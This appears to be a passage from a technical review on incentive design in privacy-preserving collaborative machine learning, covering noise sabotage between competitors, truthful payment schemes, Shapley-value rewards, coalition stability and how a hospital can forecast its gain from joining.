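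Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, look for terms that a large firm would accept. The largest firm receives everyone's data, and each other firm receives just enough to keep the ratio between its success rate (the share of its offers that customers accept) and the largest firm's unchanged. If the largest firm's success rate rises from 40% to 44%, a rival with 30% gets enough data to reach 33%. Relative market shares then stay the same, and all profits grow by the same percentage. When hotel bookings from Expedia were divided among two to ten imaginary firms, profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the firms were similar in size.

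These terms also give firms little reason to hide data, because a firm that declares fewer records receives fewer in return. In the tests, a single firm could gain at most 0.04% by under-reporting. But the firms have to send their raw records to a trusted pool, which joint training is supposed to avoid.

### Noise as a weapon

A rival may go further and try to make its partners' models worse. In the game that Dorner and colleagues study, an owner's reward is the average error of the other owners minus λ times its own error. Adding noise to its message raises the others' error but not its own, so an owner always gains by adding more. There is therefore no equilibrium with a finite amount of noise, and joint training becomes useless.

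Limiting the noise preserves much of the benefit. Suppose a coordinator would notice noise with a variance above four times the local error. All twenty members of a group then add the maximum, but each can still reduce its error to 0.21 of the local level, compared with 0.05 if everyone were honest. Rivals also have less reason to sabotage each other when they must use the shared model. Pejó and colleagues point out that a company that added noise to hurt its partner would hurt itself more than its partner.

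Dorner and colleagues propose a payment that makes honesty worthwhile. Each owner pays C times the squared distance between its message and the average message, and the other owners share the money equally. If all are honest, each owner's net payment is zero on average. With N owners, one owner's noise raises the others' errors only in proportion to 1/N², but it raises that owner's payment by nearly C times the noise variance. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium as long as C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/80 for ten owners.

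Owners would also have to pay for adding noise to protect their privacy, so they would add a limited amount instead of sending pure noise. Owners with unusual but honest data would also pay more. Dorner and colleagues warn that this could drive them away, although the group may need their data most.

Experiments tested the payments on handwritten characters from about 3,600 writers and on Twitter messages. A third of the participants were allowed to add noise. They gained by doing so when there were no payments, but did best with almost no noise when payments were large enough. On the characters, heavy noise raised the model's error measure by 0.042. At the highest payment rate, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 on the same scale. Taking the median update instead of the mean did not remove the incentive to add noise, because participants could do just as much damage by adding more.

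When payments are impractical, the coordinator can add extra noise to the average it returns to an owner whose message was far from the others. This works only if the owner needs that average, because a rival satisfied with its local model could ignore it and send unlimited noise. Dorner and colleagues overlooked this case and found it while using a language model to convert their proofs into computer-checked form. Their corrected theorem assumes that every owner relies on the shared average at least a little.

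### Which remedies need verified noise levels?

Some remedies depend on the noise an owner claims to add, others only on the messages it sends.

| Remedy | What the coordinator must know | Does it need verified noise levels? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise levels set by the coordinator but added by the owners | Whether each owner adds the agreed amount | Yes |
| Tokens for access to the model | Each owner's ε | Yes |
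| More weight for less noisy updates | How noisy each update is | Yes, or a reliable estimate |
| Payments or a noisier reply for unusual messages | Each individual message | No |
| Equal profit growth for rivals | The records themselves | No |
| Noise added by a trusted coordinator | The individual updates without noise | No |

The token mechanism assumes that owners report ε truthfully, on the grounds that lying brings no money and makes the shared model worse. In a large group, however, one owner's extra noise barely affects the model, so an owner that claimed ε_a but added more noise would get both the tokens and the privacy.

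In *WinFLoRA* (2026), the coordinator gives noisier updates less weight, so owners gain influence over the shared model by adding less noise. Each owner chooses its noise by trying out different levels, and the paper proves that this game has an equilibrium. Influence most benefits an owner whose data differ from the others', because it pulls the shared model towards that owner's data. But an owner that could understate its noise would gain influence without giving up privacy.

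A coordinator that sees individual updates can detect excessive noise fairly well in a large model, because the noise is drawn separately for each parameter and clipping limits how much the data can add to the update's length. With 10,000 parameters, the coordinator can estimate the noise variance to within about 1.4% from the length of a mostly noisy update. It can learn almost nothing about the variance from a message with a single number, such as an average. Secure aggregation hides individual messages, so it prevents this check as well as the payments and noisier replies. The hardware system that Daly and colleagues built avoids the problem by having publicly listed programs add the noise, so owners don't choose the amount.

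Even a verified noise level doesn't prove that an owner has contributed anything. An owner could leave out its data and send only the required noise, centered on zero. It would pass the check and collect its tokens while revealing nothing about its data. To catch this, the group has to measure whether an owner's updates improve the model.

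## How should the gains be divided?

If a group can measure how much each owner's updates improve the model, it can use the result to decide what each owner gets back. The reward can be money or the model itself, because a coordinator can hand out versions of different quality. The owners first have to agree on what counts as fair, and there are at least four standards:

- No owner does worse than it would by training alone.
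- All owners get equally accurate models.
- Owners that contribute more get more.
- No subgroup would do better by leaving and training together.

An example from Donahue and Kleinberg shows how these can conflict. Three small owners have 30 records each and one large owner has 300. Their true averages differ somewhat (s² = 10 and h² = 1 in the earlier notation), and no owner adds privacy noise. Each owner mixes the shared average with its own in the best proportion.

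| Who trains together | Error, small owners | Error, large owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| The three small owners | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All four | 0.280 | 0.0326 |

All four owners gain from training in the full group, but the small ones would gain slightly more without the large one. The owners could have equally accurate models only if the large owner accepted a much worse model than it already has. Whether the large owner is fairly rewarded for its contribution depends on how the group measures the reward. It supplies 77% of the records and gets by far the best estimate, but its error falls by only 2%, while the small owners' error falls by 16%.

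### The Shapley value

Reward in proportion to contribution requires a measure of contribution. This is difficult because the same data are worth more to a small group than to a large one. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the owners could join. If v(S) is the value of what a group S can achieve, owner i's Shapley value is

φ_i = the average, over all orders, of v(owners before i, plus i) − v(owners before i).

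Suppose three owners estimate an average and start with a squared error of 1. Messages with a total precision of γ reduce this error to 1/(1 + γ). A group's value is the share of the error it removes, 1 − 1/(1 + γ). Owners A and B each send a message with precision 1 and no added noise. Owner C has equally good data but adds noise with four times the variance of its average, which reduces the message's precision to 0.2.

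| When C joins | Value before | Value after | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Second | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| Last | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.021 |

Each position is equally likely, so C's Shapley value is the average of the last column, about 0.078. The same calculation gives A and B about 0.305 each, and the three values add up to the group's total of 0.688. C holds a third of the data but gets 11% of the value because of its noise.

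An exact calculation requires the value of every possible subgroup of owners. Three owners can form seven subgroups, but thirty can form more than a billion, so large groups have to estimate the values from a sample.

### Models of different quality as rewards

Money paid to one owner isn't available for another, but a model can be copied for free. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, therefore give the full model to the owner with the largest Shapley value, φ*, and weaker versions to the others. Owner i's model has the value

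r_i = (φ_i/φ*)^ρ · v(all owners).

The group chooses ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values, and at ρ = 0 everyone gets the full model. The next table applies the formula to the three owners.

| ρ | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.347 |
| 0.2 | 0.688 | 0.523 |
| 0 | 0.688 | 0.688 |

C's clean data would give it 0.5 without any collaboration. If C can't combine the reward with those data, it is better off joining only when ρ is below about 0.23. Compared with the value of its noisy message alone, which is 0.167, C gains at every ρ.

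Proportional rewards can leave an owner worse off than training alone, even without privacy noise. Sim and colleagues give an example in which two owners' data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 5 and 3. If the first owner gets the full model, worth 8, strict proportion gives the second a model worth 4.8, less than the 5 it had alone. Lowering ρ, the exponent on the ratio of Shapley values, from 1 to 0.9 raises the second owner's reward to about 5.05.

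Sim and colleagues value data by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. This avoids the need for a shared test set, which owners may not be able to agree on if, for example, one hospital wants accurate predictions for women and another for young patients. But less uncertainty doesn't always mean better predictions. In tests on diabetes and housing data, owners' predictions became worse about 15% of the time.

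A trusted central party makes each recipient's weaker model by adding noise to the other owners' data before training, and searches for the amount of noise that gives the model its intended value. It leaves the recipient's own data clean, so the recipient can't improve the model by training on that data again. However, the central party needs every owner's raw records.

### Letting each owner choose its privacy budget

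*Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets owners collaborate without sharing raw records. Each owner summarises its data in a few totals that contain everything the model needs. For linear regression, these are sums of products of the features and outcomes. The owner adds noise to the totals for its chosen ε and sends the result once. The coordinator calculates what the noisy totals imply about the model and values them by how far they change its initial beliefs. Sim and colleagues prove that, on average, any group's value falls when one of its members adds more noise.

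The coordinator can also weaken a model by counting everyone's data at a fraction of its full weight, as if the owners had fewer records. In the experiments, this gave more accurate predictions than adding extra noise did, for rewards of the same value.

The experiments used three owners and three datasets: artificial data, California house prices and diabetes records. The first and third owners kept ε at 0.2, while the second owner's ε varied from 0.004 to 12.5. These budgets use Rényi differential privacy, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. As its ε rose, the second owner went from the least valuable to the most valuable, although the third had more data. Its reward rose until it received the full model. The other owners' Shapley values fell, because their data added less to a group that already had the second owner's more accurate totals.

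These results hold only if the coordinator accounts for the noise. When it treated the noisy totals as exact, the second owner's value fell on two of the datasets as its ε rose, so the owner was penalized for protecting its data less. With a very small ε, that owner even received the full model.

For example, if all quantities follow normal distributions, owner C's clean message has an average value of 0.35 under this measure, and its noisy message 0.09. If the coordinator mistakes the noisy message for a clean one, its average value rises to 0.85, because heavy noise usually shifts the estimate a long way and the coordinator treats that shift as information.

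Sim and colleagues compare each owner's reward with a model trained on that owner's noisy totals, so their guarantee that nobody does worse than alone covers only owners who would also have to keep a model trained alone private.

### Does this pay owners to give up privacy?

A reward that rises with ε encourages owners to accept weaker protection and gives worse models to those that need strong protection. A clinic for HIV patients might have little choice but to keep ε low, and would receive a poor model as a result. The coordinator doesn't improve anyone else's model by withholding accuracy from the clinic. A hospital that raises ε also gets a better model while its patients bear the privacy loss.

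Sim and colleagues argue that without such a reward, owners may choose more protection than they need out of caution, mistrust or convenience, which makes the model worse for everyone. In their scheme, the coordinator can set a maximum ε or change how it values data to stop owners from giving up too much privacy. It can also lower ρ to help owners with little data or strict privacy needs.

A maximum ε limits how much privacy owners can give up, but they still have a reason to go up to the maximum. Lowering ρ also weakens the incentive the scheme was meant to create. If C stopped adding noise, all three owners would receive a model worth 0.75. C's reward would rise to that value from 0.175 at ρ = 1, from 0.523 at ρ = 0.2, and from 0.688 at ρ = 0. A group therefore can't fully protect owners like C and also give them a strong reason to add less noise.

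### Paying for privacy loss

Paying owners money avoids the need to hand out deliberately weakened models. It also suits a coordinator that wants the model for itself and buys access to the owners' data. Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *JSAM*, design payments for this case. An owner's privacy cost is c·ε, where ε is the privacy budget and c is the owner's cost per unit of it. Only the owner knows c, and it would overstate c if the coordinator paid whatever cost it reported.

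Let ε(c) be the budget the coordinator buys from an owner that reports c. It must never buy more from an owner that reports a higher cost. The payment is then

c·ε(c) + ∫ ε(z) dz, with the integral running from c upwards.

The first term covers the privacy cost. The second is a bonus that makes honesty the best choice. For example, suppose the coordinator buys ε = 1 from owners that report a cost up to 0.3, buys ε = 0.5 from those between 0.3 and 0.6, and buys nothing above that. An owner that reports 0.2 receives 0.45, and one that reports 0.5 receives 0.30. After subtracting the true privacy cost, they keep:

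| True cost per unit | Reports 0.2 | Reports 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The bonus makes privacy more expensive for the coordinator. When costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it has to plan as if each owner's cost were twice the true figure. Xu and colleagues call this adjusted figure the virtual cost, v. If p is the probability of selecting an owner for a place in a training round, the best budget to buy from it is proportional to

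p^(2/3) / v^(1/3).

If two owners are selected equally often and one has eight times the other's virtual cost, that owner sells half as much privacy budget but costs the coordinator four times as much in total.

The coordinator also decides whom to select. The best solution selects the cheapest owner more often than its equal share, gives most of the others an equal share and excludes the most expensive ones. In the team's earlier work, where owners had fixed budgets, the best solution never excluded anyone. Here the coordinator has to buy the budgets, and rarely selected owners are poor value because selecting an owner a thousandth as often only reduces the cost to a hundredth.

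Xu and colleagues tested the payments with 100 simulated owners on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They report an improvement over equal selection and other methods of up to 15% in one part of the paper and up to 8% in another, both when the coordinator had a small budget. With a large budget, the advantage mostly disappeared. On the photographs, accuracy was 77.4% versus 77.5% for equal selection when the owners had similar data, and 50.1% versus 48.6% when their data differed most.

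With a total payment of 1.32, only 27 of the 100 owners took part. The selection formula then gives about three quarters of all places to the cheapest owner, because the error bound depends on how much weight moves away from equal selection but not on how many owners receive it. If the owners' data differ, a model trained this way could fit one owner well and most others badly. Xu and colleagues leave fairness in selection and payment to future work.

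The payments cover each participant's expected privacy cost, but the calculation leaves out the value of receiving the model. A hospital that wants a better model for its own patients would have to work out that benefit separately.

### What are the data worth?

An owner that doesn't mind sharing may accept a low price for very valuable data. *The Fair Value of Data Under Heterogeneous Privacy Constraints in Federated Learning* (Kang, Pedarsani and Ramchandran, 2023) therefore values data by what they contribute at a given privacy level, whatever price their owner would accept. It adapts the Shapley value in two ways. The first includes the platform that collects the data in the group and gives it a share. The second lets the platform decide what fraction of the total value to pay out and requires only that the payment be divided fairly among the users.

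In their example, two people each hold one yes/no answer, and a platform estimates how common "yes" is in the population. The value is 2/3 if one person shares a clean answer and 1 if both do. When the platform counts as a member, the fair division is:

| Who shares | Platform | Each person who shares |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both | 5/9 | 2/9 |

Each person gets less when both share, because their answers can partly replace each other, while nothing can replace the platform. Under the second definition, the platform chooses what fraction of the gains to pay out, and each person receives half of that amount. The rule can therefore be fair between users and still pay them very little.

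Kang and colleagues also calculate fair payments for ten users who can each share nothing, share through secure aggregation, or share directly. If the users differ a lot, those who share directly earn the most, because the platform needs a user's own data to make good predictions for that user. If the users are similar, payments depend mainly on how much data each supplies, although users who share directly still earn more for the same amount.

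The platform can then choose the payout that leaves it with the most value after users respond. Kang and colleagues find three cases when all users have the same privacy sensitivity. If sensitivity is low, the platform pays enough for everyone to choose the least private option. If sensitivity is high, the platform offers nothing. In between, some users choose each option.

This analysis assumes that the platform knows how much users mind sharing their data. The payments in *JSAM* are designed to reveal this. How much users mind may also depend on what their data contains. Kang and colleagues note that people with a disease may be more reluctant to share, which would bias the data the platform collects. A fair payment could offset this if their data were especially useful, because their larger contribution would earn them more.

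### When does a group hold together?

Fair rewards don't keep a group together if some members can do better elsewhere. A group is core-stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving. Donahue and Kleinberg find that whether a group is core-stable depends on how freely owners can adapt the jointly trained model.

When everyone has to use the shared average and all owners have the same number of records, only the full group is stable below the earlier heterogeneity threshold, and only training alone is stable above it. With unequal sizes, an owner may want to join others who prefer different partners. In the example with two owners of 5 records and one of 25, the large owner's error would fall from 0.40 to 0.39 if it joined with one small owner, whose error would fall from 2 to 1.72. But the small owners can reach 1.5 by joining each other, so they form a pair and the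 large owner trains alone.

If each owner mixes the shared average with its own, no single owner wants to leave the full group, but subgroups still might. The three owners with 30 records are one example, because the large owner makes up 77% of the shared average. If each owner can choose a separate weight for every message, the small owners' error in the full group falls to 0.269, below the 0.278 they could reach by leaving. The full group is then always core-stable, because members can give unhelpful messages little or no weight. Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't allow separate weights, because it reveals only one combined sum.

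The group can also keep its members by adjusting rewards. In the 2020 scheme of Sim and colleagues, lowering ρ far enough makes the full group stable. They tested this with three owners, one whose data covered the whole range of a feature and two whose data covered opposite halves. The two halves were worth so much together that their owners needed larger rewards than strict proportion gave them to stay.

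*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) defines stability differently. Each owner wants to reach a target accuracy while contributing as few records as possible. An arrangement is stable if no owner can reduce its contribution and still reach its target. It is envy-free if no owner could reach its target after swapping contributions with an owner that gives less.

An envy-free arrangement always exists, since everyone can contribute the same amount. A stable arrangement exists if each owner's accuracy always rises at some minimum rate as it contributes more data, and never rises too steeply as others contribute more. If these conditions fail, there may be no stable arrangement, for example when one owner's data reveal the right answers for another's.

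A stable arrangement can use far more data than necessary. Suppose 101 owners each need the equivalent of 100 of their own records. One owner is the hub. Each of its records is worth a tenth of a record to every other owner, and each of theirs is worth a tenth of a record to the hub. The other owners' data don't help each other. The smallest total that meets everyone's needs is 1,000 records, all from the hub. But the hub needs only 100, so it cuts back. The others then have to supply more, which helps the hub and lets it cut back further. In the only stable outcome, the hub contributes nothing and the others supply 100 records each, 10,000 in total.

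Blum and colleagues compare the arrangement that needs the least data with the best stable one, in which no owner wants to contribute less. They prove that the ratio between the two totals can grow at least as fast as √k, where k is the number of owners. The same is true for the best envy-free arrangement. In their tests of federated averaging, many owners would have preferred to cut their contributions to between 1% and 25% of the original amount. Another training method came closer to stability but didn't reach it.

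Collaboration can also fail because owners know more about their own data than the coordinator does. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* describes a case where, in every equilibrium without randomised choices, either nobody takes part or only the owner with the worst data does. Payments based on each owner's effect on the others can restore full participation. Without payments, checking the data can make full participation an equilibrium with high probability, though other equilibria may remain.

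### What does privacy noise change?

Neither Donahue and Kleinberg nor Blum and colleagues include privacy noise, but the averaging example shows how it affects stability. By the earlier formula for the plain mean of noisy averages, a larger group always has lower error than a smaller one when h² is below s²/n + a². Noise therefore gives subgroups less reason to leave together, but it gives each clinic more reason to leave alone, because a clinic training alone can use clean data.

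If twenty clinics with 100 patients each train together at h² = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, their error is 0.68. A breakaway group of ten would have an error of 0.85, and a clinic alone would have an error of 1, so the full group is stable. If thirteen clinics left for other reasons, the remaining seven would fall below the break-even number of eight, and each would do better training alone. With aggregate noise, breaking away is even less attractive, because a smaller group needs more noise for the same ε.

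Different privacy budgets can give a subgroup a reason to leave after all. Suppose the twenty clinics have the same true average, but five insist on ε = 0.1 while the other fifteen use 0.5. The plain mean of all twenty has an error of 1.11, while the fifteen could reach 0.268 without the five. Weighting each message by its precision removes this reason to leave, because the five noisy messages then lower the fifteen clinics' error slightly, to 0.263.

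## Can an owner tell in advance whether it will gain?

An owner deciding whether to join, stay out or leave with a subgroup needs to know the accuracy of models that nobody has trained yet. Measuring the benefit of joint training seems to require everyone's records, which privacy rules keep apart. Pejó and colleagues point out this circularity in their two-player game, where each owner must know how accurate the joint model would be at every combination of privacy levels. In *Should We Combine Our Data?*, Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026) call it a "circular dilemma" because legal agreements, approvals and infrastructure cost money before anyone knows whether the collaboration is worthwhile.

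### Using error bounds as forecasts

Wu and colleagues propose using their error bounds to predict the outcome before training. The owner needs everyone's dataset sizes and privacy budgets, which reveal almost nothing about individual records. But when ε rose from 1 to 10, they measured a 100-fold improvement in the loan model, whereas the theorem for the algorithm they ran would have predicted only a tenfold improvement. The constants also depend on the number of rounds, so Wu and colleagues fitted the trend to the results of finished runs.

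An owner can avoid fitting constants by running a trial on its own records. The group agrees beforehand on everything that determines the amount of noise, so the owner can add the planned noise during training and measure how much accuracy it loses. The trial uses none of the owner's privacy budget if the owner keeps the result to itself.

Like the bounds, the rehearsal predicts only how much the noise will reduce performance. The owner still doesn't know how well a joint model without noise would work for its own patients.

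### Imitating a partner with one's own data

Pejó and colleagues estimate the missing benefit by self-division:

1. The owner splits its records at random into two parts, in the same size ratio as the two real datasets.
2. It trains on one part alone and on both together, with different amounts of noise.
3. It uses the improvement as a forecast for the real collaboration and calculates the equilibrium.

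This requires only the partner's dataset size and preferences, and reveals nothing else. In a test with Netflix ratings, the forecasts had a typical error of about 0.001. That sounds tiny, but it equals 0.1 percentage points, and the gains themselves were small. Without noise, joint training reduced the two companies' prediction errors by 0.31% and 0.17%, compared with forecasts of 0.28% and 0.17%. (The paper's table seems to swap the companies' true values. This order matches the utilities in its text.)

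Both companies correctly forecast that they should collaborate, but they were wrong about whether to add noise. Each forecast that adding noise at ε = 4 would lower its accuracy by 0.03 points and reduce its privacy loss by only 0.02, so neither would add any. In the true equilibrium, both add noise at ε = 4. For one company, the noise actually lowered accuracy by about 0.02 points, so a forecasting error of 0.01 was enough to change the predicted choice.

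Self-division also works best at a particular dataset size. Pejó and colleagues suggest that the number of ratings times the density (the share of user–film pairs with a rating) should be about 100,000. They derived this rule from datasets with a density of about 5% and applied it to one with about 1%, so it may not hold more widely. Size probably matters partly because the parts are smaller than the real datasets, which exaggerates both the value of extra records and the harm from noise.

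A more serious problem is that random parts of one dataset follow the same pattern, so an owner can't detect heterogeneity by splitting its own data. In the averaging example, a clinic that splits its 100 patients into two halves would find that combining them reduces the error from 2 to 1, and would conclude that a partner of equal size halves its error. But if the clinics' true averages have variance h² = 2, sharing a plain average without noise would raise its error from 1 to 1.5. Splitting by site or year instead of at random would show how sensitive the model is to differences in the data, but not how different the partner's data are.

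### Testing a partner's data under encryption

Other methods use the partner's real data but keep it hidden. *Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Asghar, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that a company can use to check whether a partner's data would improve its model. The paper's example is two antivirus companies whose experts have labelled different malware samples.

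The test combines two techniques. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers, so that decrypting the result gives the same answer as a calculation on the originals. Label differential privacy protects only each record's label, such as the type of malware. The other features stay visible. The test then works as follows:

1. The partner sends its features openly and its labels in encrypted form.
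2. For each batch, the company calculates an encrypted gradient from the encrypted labels.
3. It adds encrypted noise supplied by the partner, and a random mask that hides its model.
4. The partner decrypts the masked, noisy gradient and sends it back. The company removes the mask and continues training without encryption.
5. The company tests the finished model on its own held-out records, and both sides learn whether it beats the company's existing model.

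Decrypting the noisy gradients saves a lot of time, because fully encrypted training can take from 30 seconds to several days for a single batch of 60 records. The table shows accuracy on held-out data. The running times don't include preparing the encrypted noise.

| Dataset | Company alone | Pooled data, no noise | Test at ε = 0.5 | Test at ε = 0.1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 72.9% | 84.7% | 84.2% | 77.3% | 11 minutes |
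| Seeds | 80.8% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 61.3% | 13 minutes |
| Wine | 79.8% | 93.0% | 93.2% | 77.9% | 13 minutes |
| Abrupto (artificial) | 84.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 77.9% | 4.5 hours |
| Drebin (Android malware) | 85.7% | 94.7% | 88.6% | 70.1% | 23 hours |

At ε = 0.5, the test correctly favoured collaboration on all five datasets. At ε = 0.1, it gave the wrong answer on four, so a negative result may only reflect too much noise. The potential gains were also unusually large. In the Drebin test, the company had about 170 apps and its partner about 11,500. An owner hoping for a one-percentage-point improvement would need a much more precise test.

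Preparing the noise took another hour for Iris and 60 hours for Drebin, though the partner can do this beforehand. (The paper's text gives shorter running times than its table.) Ordinary training on the pooled Drebin data takes about three seconds. The partner could instead change some labels at random and hand over the altered data, which is much simpler. On Drebin at ε = 0.5, this gave 87.4%, almost as good as the encrypted test, but it failed on the three small datasets.

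A positive result can also be due to luck. Asghar and colleagues prove that if the partner's labels are worthless, they appear to raise accuracy by at least g with probability at most exp(−2mg²), where m is the number of test records. For 1,000 records and a gain of five percentage points, this probability is below 1%. The proof requires equal numbers of each label in the test set, and they expect the bound to hold only if the company's own data are representative. If nearly all of the company's records have the same label, a partner that attaches the opposite label to everything can seem helpful.

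The test measures the company's gain from pooling the data openly, not from joint training with noise, and it doesn't show whether the partner would gain too. Hospitals could rarely use it, because they can't share their patients' features with each other.

### Can a test protect both sides completely?

Haghifam and colleagues study a test of whether a single model from an agreed class can fit both datasets. The test protects every record on both sides without a trusted third party. A trusted party could detect a conflict once the best model makes roughly 1/ε mistakes on the combined data.

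Without a trusted party, the test becomes much less sensitive. For linear classifiers with d features and m possible records, there are cases where no such test can reliably detect fewer than about d · ln(m/d)/ε mistakes. With ten features, a million possible records and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,150 mistakes, leaving out constants. The paper's best algorithm needs about d³ · ln(m)/ε mistakes, or 138,000 in this example. Larger datasets don't reduce these numbers, but the same number of mistakes is a smaller share of the records.

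The test is guaranteed to have a 90% chance of approving compatible datasets only if some model fits both without a single mistake. Patients with identical records often have different outcomes, so even one hospital's data would usually fail this condition. Compatible data may also add nothing useful.

A less demanding approach measures how similar the datasets are. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (Fuentes, Xu and Chen, 2025) trains a simple model under encryption to tell which of two hospitals a record came from. The harder this is, the more similar their data and the better partners they should be. The hospitals learn only the final score, but it has no added noise, so repeated comparisons can gradually reveal information.

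This was tested on 12 US hospitals that predicted deaths in intensive care. Each hospital started with 1,500 records and added 1,500 from each partner. Predictions improved at 10 of the 12 hospitals when each partnered only with the hospital most similar to it, and at all 12 when each had two or three partners. The next table compares ways of choosing three partners.

| How the hospital chose | Median gain in ROC-AUC | Standard deviation |
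|---|---|---|
| Encrypted score on all records | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Same score on 300 unencrypted records per hospital | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Same score on 30 unencrypted records per hospital | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Similar mix of men and women | 0.012 | 0.022 |

A hospital that quadruples a small dataset often gains whichever partners it chooses, so the score's advantage over the simpler methods is better evidence for it than the number of hospitals that improved. That advantage is small, and each result comes from only 400 test patients. For one hospital, the score was a poor guide, and three random partners might have done as well. The score helps a hospital choose partners, but it doesn't show whether private joint training beats local training, because the hospitals pooled their records without noise.

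### Extrapolating from a small pilot

Even 30 records per hospital were often enough to find good partners, although some hospitals then ended up with worse models. Fuentes and colleagues note that some contracts require a 1% sample before negotiations begin. Patients in an unencrypted sample have no privacy protection.

To forecast how much it will gain, an owner can start with a learning curve from its own data. Suppose a hospital trains on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 of its records and gets error rates of 24%, 22% and 21%. Each doubling brings half the improvement of the previous one, which fits the curve

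error = 20% + 1% · (10,000/n).

With 100,000 similar records, the forecast is 20.1%. Before accounting for noise, the hospital could gain 0.9 percentage points by training with nine similar hospitals, and at most one point no matter how many join.

If the outcome is rare, the number of patients who have it matters more than the total number of patients. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), the joint model was better than the local one in 33 of 50 comparisons, and hospitals with few deaths gained the most.

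The amount of data at which local training catches up differs between studies, so an owner can't rely on a figure from another study. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) found that local models ranked patients less accurately than a model from other hospitals, even with large local samples. In the more recent study of three US health systems, local models became competitive at around 3,000 examples.

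A joint pilot also captures differences between hospitals, but simple extrapolation from it overstates the effect of privacy noise, which matters less as datasets grow. At ε = 0.1, a pilot with 100 records from each of ten hospitals would show a large loss, even if the same hospitals would gain with 10,000 records each. The forecast should therefore scale the sampling error by 1/n and the squared error from noise by roughly 1/n².

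A pilot that uses real patients' data also uses up privacy budget, because its results depend on their records. If the total is ε = 0.5 and the pilot uses 0.1, only 0.4 remains for training, which raises the noise variance by 56%. Reserving some patients for the pilot and leaving them out of the main training often adds less noise. No patient then contributes to both, so the pilot doesn't reduce the budget for training. Reserving 5% of the records raises the noise variance by only about 11%.

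Yashwanth and colleagues let owners measure their benefit during training, but by then they have already sent updates, and early results can be misleading.

If a group already has a shared model, a newcomer can test that model against its own on its patients without revealing anything. The test needs patients that neither model used in training. *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients* (2026) uses a separate sample of this kind and distinguishes the gain for one pair of models from the average gain if training were repeated. A single pilot measures only the gain for one pair.

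### A checklist for one hospital

Suppose the hospital with 10,000 records can join nine others of the same size at ε = 0.5. It has 2,000 more patients for testing.

| What it must know | How it can find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error of its own model | Test on held-out patients | 21.0% |
| Value of more patients like its own | Extrapolate its learning curve | 0.9 points better |
| Cost of the noise | Train at home with the planned noise | 0.3 points worse |
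| Smallest gain worth the privacy loss | Decide before seeing the results | 0.2 points |
| Whether hospitals share patients | Compare referral statistics | Assume none |
| Cost of differences between hospitals | Test the group's model on its own patients | Unknown |

If the other hospitals' patients are similar, the forecast error is 20.4%, a gain of 0.6 points. The hospital should join as long as differences between the hospitals raise its error by less than 0.4 points.

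Shared patients could also change the decision. If a patient can appear in two of the hospitals, each must halve its ε. By the formula of Wu and colleagues, the harm from the noise then rises to 1.2 points, and joining makes the model worse.

The differences between hospitals are harder to measure. If exactly one of the two models is right for 6% of patients, a test on 2,000 patients has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. That is precise enough to reject a very unsuitable model, but reducing the margin to 0.4 points would take about 14,000 test patients, more than the hospital has in total.

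## What have working collaborations gained?

A hospital that can't measure its partners' data in advance can still look at what earlier collaborations achieved. Results exist for drug companies, hospitals and banks. A data owner needs to know how the joint model compares with its own local model, but several projects report a different comparison.

| Collaboration | Members | What the model does | Joint model compared with |
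|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY, 2019–2022 | 10 drug companies | Predicts effects of molecules | Each company's own model |
| Federated OpenFold3, 2026 | 5 drug companies | Predicts how a molecule sits in a protein | Public models and each company's own |
| EXAM, 2021 | 20 hospitals and institutes | Predicts oxygen needs of COVID-19 patients | Local models |
| FeTS, 2022 | 71 sites | Outlines brain tumours | A public model |
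| Swift trial, 2025 | 13 banks | Detects payment fraud | A model from one institution |

None of these results comes with a stated ε. They show the gain from training on joint data when records stay with their owners, in some cases with secure aggregation, but not how much of that gain would remain after adding noise for privacy.

### Ten drug companies with small gains

MELLODDY was an EU-backed project in which ten competing drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained a model to predict whether molecules are active or toxic. They used about 100 million measurements on some 20 million compounds, from more than 40,000 assays (laboratory tests of a molecule's effects). They supplemented these with another 2 billion measurements from quick screening tests.

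The companies rarely run the same assays, so they trained only the earlier layers of the network together. Each kept its last layer private, because that layer produces the predictions for its own assays. Secure aggregation hid each company's updates. To choose settings, the companies first split their own data among imaginary partners, much like the self-division test for two owners.

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* reports that all ten participants did better with the joint models than with their own on all three measures. The joint models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% better at estimating how active they are. They also gave confident predictions for about a 10% wider range of molecules.

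The first two percentages are shares of the remaining distance to a perfect score. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the companies' own classification scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which approaches 1 when a model finds nearly all active molecules with few false alarms. A company that starts at 0.7 is 0.3 short of a perfect score, so a 4% gain raises its score to 0.712. For the activity estimates, an R² of 0.35 would rise to 0.363.

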